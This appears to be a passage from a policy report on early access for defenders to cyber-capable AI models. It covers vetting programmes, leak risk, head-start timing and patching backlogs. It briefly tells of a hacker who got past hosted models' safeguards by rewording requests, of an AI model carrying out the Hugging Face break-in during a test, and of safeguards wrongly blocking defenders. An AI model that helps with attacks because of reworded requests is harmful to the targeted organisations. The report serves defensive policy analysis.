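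A rural hospital should probably not receive a powerful hacking model directly. It buys most of its software and equipment, so it could find flaws but not fix them. It also has to keep its systems running all day. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that for hospitals and utilities, patching every vulnerability is disruptive and often unnecessary. A hospital needs advice on which flaws attackers are likely to use and what to do when it cannot install a patch, such as isolating a device from the network. Ee and Kraprayoon point to UPGRADE, a US government programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated tools for hospitals. It brings together equipment makers, security experts and hospital IT staff, and one team is building digital replicas of whole hospitals for testing. A developer could give early access to teams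 like these and to medical device makers.

A water utility may have more urgent tasks than finding zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who must fix them. Of five attacks on infrastructure that the differential-access framework reviews, three exploited no major software vulnerability, and bad settings were the main problem in the other two as well. In the 2020 attacks on Israeli water systems, for example, the operators had left remote controls exposed with weak authentication. A tool that lists a utility's equipment and spots unauthorised connections between its office and control networks could prevent more attacks than a model that excels at finding zero-days. The natural early recipients are the makers of the control equipment and the specialist firms that monitor industrial networks.

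### Access on a weaker defender's behalf

An intermediary should receive access when the weaker defender could neither keep the model secure nor act on its findings, and when the intermediary can already repair, configure or monitor the defender's systems. Equipment makers, cloud hosts and managed security companies often meet these conditions for hundreds of customers, but a consultant who can only send a hospital a list of flaws does not. Defenders that write their own software, such as large banks, have good reason to hold access themselves, because an outsider would need to see their private code.

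Relying on intermediaries has its own risks. The framework cites the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders inserted malicious code into one software company's routine update and reached 18,000 organisations. Security vendors also have little incentive to build products for small organisations with unusual needs, according to Ee and Kraprayoon, who suggest that governments pay for engineers to work inside such organisations. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos, a closed model, costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and intermediaries would have to absorb that cost or pass it on. A developer can reduce these commercial problems by making early access conditional on serving particular kinds of customer at a price they can afford. Once the weights are public, an intermediary can run the model on its own hardware, so it no longer depends on the developer's prices.

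### How many defenders should take part

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that open models let many teams find and repair vulnerabilities. They acknowledge the loss of control over released weights but conclude that governments should not prohibit them. A short early-access window is compatible with that position, since everyone eventually gets the weights. Five of the signatories (Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation) are also listed as Glasswing partners in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, so they had already accepted selective access to a closed model. The argument about many teams is harder to answer, because a selected group will overlook code it does not know or use, and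 everyone else has to search with weaker tools during the window.

Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thinks that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders behind. He cites the hosted models that refused to help Hugging Face after its break-in. But an early-access window is only meant to provide a delay, which is worth having if the chosen defenders use it. The incident is also weaker evidence than Williamson suggests, because it concerned the safeguards on hosted models, and Commey notes that nobody has compared how different models would have handled the same material. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping those safeguards and having a vetted self-hosted model ready for cases like this. Williamson's broader worry is justified in one situation in Commey's model, where sophisticated attackers find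 substitutes faster than excluded defenders do and restriction therefore gives those attackers an advantage in access.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours market-based access to AI, objects that selective schemes reward large firms with lawyers and lobbyists, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI began with well-known companies when they restricted their closed models. There is some support for this, since organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The best defence of choosing large firms is that their repairs also protect customers who never took part. R Street expects a bank to beat an attacker who has the same model, because the bank can scan its own source code. That is plausible for software the bank writes, but for software it buys, the bank has to wait for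 the vendor's patch, so early access for the vendor may protect the bank better than access of its own.

R Street also doubts that restriction achieves much, because attackers already have comparable models. It cites tests by the security start-up Aisle in which all eight cheap open-weight models detected a flaw that Mythos had found in the FreeBSD operating system. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, and finding a flaw there is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. Exploiting a flaw also takes further skill. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that Mythos scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, against 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time.

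The same study also has evidence on companies without access, again for a closed model. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos, and the Glasswing companies were now finding more of their own flaws. A researcher who had previously worked only on those companies' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Selective access thus indirectly benefited some of the firms left out. Chinese and Russian companies remained excluded because Anthropic's terms bar them from all its models. An open-weight developer should be wary of copying that rule, because many people outside China use Lenovo computers and Huawei equipment, and attackers anywhere could use the model to search those products for flaws from the day of release.

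*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) favours a middle course of giving many verified defenders monitored access. It warns that a small closed circle makes the defensive benefit narrow and dependent on one company's private decisions. Its example is OpenAI's trusted-access programme, which has admitted thousands of individuals and reserves the most permissive closed models for those who accept the most checks. Such broad access would answer much of R Street's complaint about favouritism, but recipients would still depend on the provider. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the benefits go to those who can afford and operate the best systems, and that someone else can revoke their access. R Street cites the example of a US government decision to bar foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, which ended up shutting out all users, including American defenders.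 Defenders waiting for open weights face this risk only until the weights are published.

In Anthropic's July statement replying to the open letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, which underlies much of the case for it. He thought the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology, and wanted testing before release to settle the question. Testing can show whether a model is better at writing exploits than patches, but the balance also depends on how many hospitals will install a patch and how many volunteers would have used the model well, which testing cannot show. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Commey observes that a laboratory that profits from restriction may want more of it than is good for society, while one that gains customers by publishing weights may want too little.

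The group's coverage therefore matters more than its size. Commey concludes that selected defenders can stand in for broad access only if the software they cover and the speed at which they deploy protection resemble those of everyone at risk. A developer can check this before the window opens by listing the kinds of system its model is good at attacking, working out who can repair each one, and seeing whether they or a suitable intermediary will take part. If large gaps remain and nobody can fill them, giving the same recipients more time will not help the people left out, and the argument for releasing the model sooner becomes stronger.

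## How developers give defenders access

Once a developer has chosen its defenders, it has to let them use the model without letting them keep it or pass it on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each ran a programme for this in 2026, all for closed models. The three procedures are much the same. A defender applies, proves its identity and agrees to limits on what it will do. It then uses the model over the internet with some safeguards relaxed, while the developer keeps records and can end access.

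### From application to revocation

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, one administrator applies for an organisation and supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Independent researchers apply individually with a passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. According to Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI also asks individuals for a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processes.

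An identity check doesn't show whether someone is competent or honest, so Anthropic asks for more evidence from people who want to do offensive work. Penetration-testing firms, for example, break into clients' systems with their permission to find weaknesses. A small firm without industry accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Under the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may also turn an organisation down if someone could compel it to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

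Permitted uses are difficult to set because attackers and defenders often make the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from the code's owner or from someone trying to get into somebody else's system. Developers therefore set rules about whose systems a member may work on. Anthropic's approval covers a member's own code and equipment. Members need a separate approval for each service they provide to customers. An equipment maker that wants to protect hundreds of hospitals would need this second approval. In the simplest arrangement for customer work, the member's staff run the model and the customer receives only finished work, such as patched code.

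Members also get a model that refuses less. Developers can either remove the filters outside the model or train the model further for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the two methods on advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests with its usual safeguards and only 2.0 per cent without the external filters, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further for security work, completed 95.0 per cent. The requests were close to real attacks, so the 2.0 per cent does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all ordinary defensive work.

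Attackers can train away an open-weight model's refusals after its release, so defenders who received only the refusing version would have prepared for a weaker model than the one attackers will use. An early-access window therefore needs a version with reduced refusals, at least for defenders who test how far an attack could go.

Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. By default, its staff must also be able to review activity that automated checks flag. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support such reviews, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there. OpenAI warns in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may limit its more permissive models where it keeps no records, or where customers use them through another company's platform and it can see less of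 who is using them and why. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires members to do some of this monitoring themselves by tracking their own employees' use.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Its two higher tiers also limit the number of users. If an organisation exceeds that limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its users automatically lose access until it is back within the limit. A developer can no longer restrict access in these ways once it publishes a model's weights.

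Anthropic aims to decide on basic defensive access within two days and on access for penetration testers within two weeks, although high demand has slowed decisions on penetration testers. Approval to serve customers takes about another week, so a testing firm that needed it as well would wait about three weeks even if Anthropic met its targets. That is longer than the two-week window Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3. A developer planning a short window therefore has to vet defenders before the model is ready.

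### Why defenders should not receive the weights early

An open-weight developer could skip much of this by sending the weights to its chosen defenders, since everyone will have them soon anyway. The trouble is that one leaked copy ends the window. If each of n recipients has an independent probability p of losing its copy before the release date, the probability that at least one of them does is

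1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of letting the weights leak, the probability of a leak is about 40 per cent with 50 recipients and about 87 per cent with 200. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a developer that hands out weights has to keep the group very small. Thieves can also steal the login to a hosted model, but the developer can then close the account.

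Hosted access also lets the developer give some people the model's output without letting them prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when users can prompt a model directly, and much less likely when they can only receive a particular output. A security product might run Mythos in the background and show its user a list of suggested patches, but give the user no way to ask for an exploit. Such a product could serve hospitals and small utilities that would fail the checks for direct access, and they would not have to buy hardware to run the model.

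The main disadvantage is that defenders have to send private material to somebody else's servers. A power company may reasonably refuse to upload its control system code to a developer in another country. As a compromise, a cloud company that the defender already trusts can host the model. Amazon offers GPT-5.6-Cyber to eligible customers this way through Bedrock, according to AWS's *Daybreak Red*. This adds one holder of the weights instead of hundreds, though the developer sees less of what members do. Defenders can also save their most sensitive work until the weights are published and they can run the model on their own machines, but by then attackers will have it too.

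### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic initially gave about 50 outside organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named eleven of them as partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The more than 40 others build or maintain critical software. The organisations could use the model on their own systems and on open-source code, and many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks.

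Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million per organisation if divided equally, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The company said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, so members had no release date to work towards.

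On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing, from over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company wanted to add industries the first group had covered poorly, such as power, water and healthcare, and suppliers whose code many other organisations use. It looked for organisations whose code could be catastrophic if successfully attacked, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the new members included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

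This is a good rule for choosing the first members, but it leaves out nearly everyone else. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but the expanded programme had about 200 members. The company said it could not yet offer Mythos-level abilities to the public because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had good enough safeguards against misuse.

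A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic announced Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos-class models, as Axios reported. This was nine weeks after Glasswing launched. Fable 5 blocked dual-use cyber work, meaning tasks useful to both attackers and defenders, so the public could use the model's general abilities but only vetted users could use its hacking abilities.

In August Anthropic let more organisations use Mythos 5 for defence without giving them direct access to the model. Companies on its Enterprise plan could use a product called Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan code they owned. The product lists flaws and suggests fixes, and a person has to approve each patch. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software.

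The company finally opened applications for Mythos-class models on 6 October, 26 weeks after Glasswing began. It did so by expanding the Cyber Verification Program, which had until then offered a single level of access to weaker models, and dividing it into three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, and there is no default limit on users.
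- **Red Team Access** is for penetration-testing firms and in-house teams that imitate attackers. Each organisation can have up to 75 users.
- **Specialized Access** allows authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

Existing Glasswing members move to the third tier. Anthropic says most infrastructure operators do not need that tier because Defense Access suits them better. Approved users in every tier may still have some requests refused, and Anthropic bans certain activities in all tiers, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

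### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started with a larger group but gave most members less access. Its pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, opened on 5 February with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model the public could also use. People who verified their identity got fewer refusals. Security teams could also ask to join an invitation-only scheme for more capable or more permissive models. OpenAI offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and infrastructure.

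On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its Trusted Access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued that no company should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and that access should depend on clear criteria and increasingly automatic checks. The most thoroughly vetted users could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and could analyse software without its source code. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) reports that individuals verified themselves online and companies applied through an OpenAI account representative.

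OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the access levels differ. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers to write a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test program to try it on, but declines if the user then asks it to attack a live internet address. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepts that request too, builds the attack and checks it on the test program. OpenAI said the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable.

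In August OpenAI split access into two tiers within Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue gives members general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outside filters, for reviewing code, investigating break-ins and testing patches. Daybreak Red gives them models with extra cyber training, for developing exploits and simulating attacks. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark, but worse on an internal test that also scored the quality of the written report, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short, so a maintainer who has to act on a report may be better off with the general model. Axios reports that OpenAI now also lets companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build the models into products and services for their own customers.

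OpenAI was more cautious with Astra, the first model it rated as "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said that a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber abilities first and Daybreak Blue members would get them later. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the testers included the US government and companies already in the trusted-access programme, but that OpenAI declined to name them. Outsiders could not tell which systems those testers could protect.

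OpenAI released the rest of Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Those few days gave defenders very little early access, and safety was only part of the reason for the delay. Notebookcheck reports that a spokesperson also mentioned limited computing capacity, and that Sam Altman called the rollout "messy".

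The limits on Astra's cyber abilities lasted much longer. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that on 5 November, two months after the launch, OpenAI still described defensive use of Astra as early testing and was extending it to more Daybreak Blue members. OpenAI also introduced GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth cybersecurity model of the year. A few approved Daybreak Red customers received it first, and the other Red members were to follow over the next weeks.

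### Comparing the two

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | About 50 organisations in April, about 200 in June, wider applications from October | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams from April |
| What members received | A model withheld from the public | Mostly public models with fewer refusals; specialised models for a smaller group |
| Vetting | Early members chosen for the damage an attack on them could do; later applicants show identity, security controls and, for offensive work, experience | Identity checks for everyone, with stricter checks for more permissive models |
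| Cost | Up to $100 million in credits, then $25 and $125 per million tokens for Mythos Preview | $10 million in credits at the start; Astra costs $10 and $50 per million tokens |
| Time before general availability | Nine weeks from Glasswing to Fable 5, which blocked dual-use cyber work | Days for Astra, with its advanced cyber abilities held back for longer |

Comparing member counts exaggerates the difference in breadth between the two programs. Most of OpenAI's thousands of members got an easier version of something they could already use, while Glasswing members got a model that nobody else had. A defender window is closer to Glasswing in this respect.

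Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6 Astra* that Astra's price is the same as Fable 5's, which is two-fifths of what Anthropic set for Mythos Preview. For volunteers and small suppliers, the credits probably matter more than the price, because scanning a large codebase uses many tokens at either rate. During the early-access window, defenders depend on what the developer charges, but once the weights are public they can choose among hosting companies or buy their own hardware.

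The periods before Fable 5 and Astra became generally available cannot serve as a guide for early access to an open-weight model, because their developers still controlled the dangerous abilities at release. Publishing weights would release the general and dangerous abilities on the same day, so defenders' work would need to be well advanced by then.

When early access lasts a few weeks, OpenAI's standing pool of verified users is the more useful design, because members could begin on the first day. Anthropic's way of choosing members is better suited to deciding which of them should start, and a developer could combine the two.

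### When safeguards block defenders

Vetting is of little use if the model then refuses to help, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its July 2026 break-in. Two hosted models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2 and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials in those records stayed on Hugging Face's servers during the analysis.

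Other defenders have had similar trouble. A security practitioner named Krell told SC Media that he still used the older Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of exploits. Axios found in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

Trusted access is supposed to prevent this, and it existed at the time. But OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack, which OpenAI's own models had carried out during an internal test, as part of its response (OpenAI, 2026). An organisation under attack has no time to apply. Anthropic now aims to approve Defense Access, which covers this kind of investigation, within two days, but Hugging Face's analysis took less time than that. Infrastructure operators and security firms should therefore enrol before they need help.

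Stronger safeguards can block more legitimate defensive work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their systems.

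A closed-model developer can correct such mistakes over several months, but a defender blocked by a filter for two days loses a seventh of a two-week window. Before the window opens, the developer should test members' real tasks, including the analysis of live malware, and have staff available to lift mistaken blocks quickly. Defenders can also keep an older open-weight model as a fallback, as Hugging Face did, though it will miss anything only the new model can find.

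### Google and the open-weight developers

Google launched its equivalent, the Fairwind Program, on 2 September with more than 650 partners. The programme gives priority to governments, infrastructure operators and the makers of widely used technology. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes early access as a "vital adaptation window" in which defenders can strengthen their systems before attackers exploit the same abilities.

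Google at first offered defenders Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a small, cheap model, together with CodeMender, a tool that writes and checks fixes. By November it was also giving vetted defenders its most capable model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber safeguards, according to Shao. Google's rules do little for defenders who depend on others. The company investigates applicants' security history and ethical record, lets only their internal security teams use the models, and forbids them to share or resell access. A supplier could still use Fairwind to fix its own products, but could not offer the model to its customers.

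Among open-weight developers, Z.ai came closest to this kind of early access when it gave selected security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3. Other developers already have much of what they would need. OpenAI has published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and could give Daybreak members access to a successor before releasing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model eleven days before publishing its weights, and could have limited access to defenders during that time. It would have needed a list of vetted members and a version of the model that refused less, and would have had to give up eleven days of sales to everyone else.

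## How long the window needs to be

A window is long enough if defenders finish their repairs before attackers can use an equivalent model. The developer decides when to publish its own weights, but it cannot stop a rival from releasing a similar model first, and it cannot make a hospital install an update.

### The head start

Four dates determine how much time a defender really gets:

- **A** is the date the defender can first use the model.
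- **R** is the date on which the developer plans to publish the weights.
- **E** is the date attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere.
- **L** is the date of any leak. If there is no leak, L drops out.

The head start is the time from A to whichever of the other three dates comes first:

H = min(R, E, L) − A

Suppose defenders get a model on 1 March and the developer plans to publish the weights 90 days later, on 30 May. If another laboratory publishes an equally capable model on 15 April, the head start is only 45 days. Moving the release to 28 August would double the announced window, but the head start would still end on 15 April. A leak of the weights that day would also end it. After either event, the delay mostly keeps the model away from defenders outside the chosen group.

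How long the window needs to be can differ between attackers. If a spy agency steals the weights and keeps them to itself, defenders lose their head start against that agency, but an amateur may still have to wait for the public release. Some delay can therefore still be worthwhile after a private theft, but much less so once anyone can download an equivalent model.

The head start also differs between defenders, as Project Glasswing shows. Its model, Claude Mythos Preview, is closed, so there is no R. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic and dated 29 September, says that similarly capable models had by then reached malicious actors, and gives the open-weight GLM-5.3 as an example. If Z.ai published those weights when its two-week delay ended, on 28 August, then partners that began on 7 April had a head start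 of 143 days, and those already using the model before the announcement had a few weeks more. The organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June had at most 87 days, and probably fewer, because each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

### How long each stage takes

Defensive work has five stages. The first, onboarding, covers vetting, contracts and technical preparation, and ends at A, when the defender can use the model. The defender then searches for flaws, verifies that they are real, repairs them and gets the repairs installed. Nearly all the available measurements come from closed models. They all concern software, and biological defences take far longer.

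Onboarding can take days or months. Anthropic's targets for its later programme add up to about three weeks for a testing firm that serves customers, while CISA got full access to Mythos about two months after Glasswing began. Defenders also need time to learn how to use a model well. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits its results both to the models and to better techniques for steering them and filtering their output. Anthropic now shares some of the tools it built with its partners, including one that maps a codebase, runs many scans at once and sorts the results. A new member who starts with these tools should need less time to prepare.

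Finding software flaws has become very quick. Anthropic reported on 22 May that, after one month, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had confirmed or repaired. It did publish figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which had produced 23,019 possible flaws by the same date.

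An open-weight model can also find a long list of flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had found 2,436 flaws with GLM-5.3, of which 1,097 were of medium to high severity and some were about 40 years old.

Verifying bugs is slower than finding them because people do much of the verification. When Anthropic used Claude to look for bugs in Firefox, three researchers checked the first one before reporting it. By the time they submitted the report, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged them to send everything in bulk without checking each crash.

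For the open-source search with Mythos Preview, six outside security firms tried to reproduce each finding, reassessed its severity and wrote a report for the maintainer. By 22 May they and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws but only 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had by then reported an estimated 530 flaws of that severity to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

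The queues were longer by 2 November, when Anthropic (2026) published new totals. The totals cover all severities and include findings from other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

| Point reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 16% |
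| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
| Patched | 629 | 2% |

The reported and confirmed flaws only partly overlap. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported flaws straight to maintainers without an outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and it has not yet had the capacity to report many of the confirmed ones.

Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings by 22 May. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a post for the security company VulnCheck, estimated that this took about 60 days and that clearing the backlog at the same pace would take about 2.4 years. That estimate is probably too high, because many candidates will turn out not to need a report. But reporting did not speed up afterwards. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic added about 91 candidates a day but reported only about 21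 findings a day, down from 27. Part of the slowdown may come from a change in counting. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings were duplicates and that the November total leaves them out.

For open-source software, fixing flaws is an even tighter bottleneck than verifying them. Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That figure is a poor basis for planning because it can only include flaws already patched, and maintainers had patched just one in seven at the time. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

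Anthropic also gave more reassuring reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. By November, the age of the reports explained much less. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. This figure is rough because some early reports were duplicates and Anthropic may have missed some fixes.

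In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that the company was asking people to trust figures whose details it would not release. Anthropic had opened a ledger of individual findings on 22 May, but it names the affected software only after a flaw's disclosure window closes. Nearly five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws while Anthropic's dashboard counted 421. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in finding fault, but the difference in ratings matters for anyone planning a window, because defenders who skip human verification to save time will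 spend some of their limited repair time on flaws that are less serious than the model's ratings suggest.

Companies that repair their own code can work much faster. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Business customers using Claude Security with Opus 4.7, a closed model already available to the public, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says much of the difference is because these companies did not have to report each flaw to somebody else and wait for a volunteer. Mozilla is close to a best case because it has an experienced security team and full control of its code.

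The Glasswing figures do not cover installation, the last stage. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, whether or not anybody has installed it. The closest available measure of how long installation takes is the time organisations allow for it before publishing the details of a flaw. Anthropic says the software industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch, and Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly.

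Slow installation of patches is more dangerous than it used to be because models can work backwards from a patch to an attack. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Each attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, can also turn Firefox patches into exploits. A patch published a few days before the weights therefore gives attackers a useful clue while most users are still unprotected.

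### When attackers catch up

For a closed model, the best guide to E is the capability lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to match a closed one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it in July 2026 by giving open and closed models the same hacking tasks and comparing the release dates of models that did about equally well.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. The second was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.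 On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. These two results give the range of four to seven months.

AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it uses few simulated networks, and a model may stop because it plans poorly rather than because it lacks hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their true lag may be a little shorter.

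The research group Epoch AI combines about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single score called the Cyber ECI, a version of its general capabilities index. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) used this score to estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model, and that closed models had reached the same level six to seven months earlier.

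A third estimate uses how long tasks take people. Ten offensive security professionals helped estimate the times for 291 tasks, and the researchers then measured the task length at which each model succeeded 50% of the time. By this measure, the open-weight GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind, according to 4o4-ai's summary of Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI.

Three different methods agree on roughly half a year, which is encouraging. But all three rely on past data, and AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Less than four months later, by Anthropic's own account, at least one company had published the weights of such a model.

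Whether GLM-5.3 was equivalent to Mythos Preview depends on the test. Counting back the six-to-seven-month lag on Epoch's index from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This would suggest that GLM-5.3 had not caught up. On ExploitBench, however, the two models scored within three points of each other in separately reported tests. A developer should therefore estimate E for the particular ability that worries it, such as building exploits, rather than for hacking in general.

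For simple attacks, E has already passed. Risky Business, a security publication, describes a hacker who gave vague, unskilled instructions to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and let them find exposed services, write exploits and collect data. Both were hosted models with safeguards, but the hacker got around these by describing the work in the right way. Risky Business thinks the same person could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a local machine. Early access to a new model, however long, would not give defenders a head start against this kind of attack.

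### Why general lags are different

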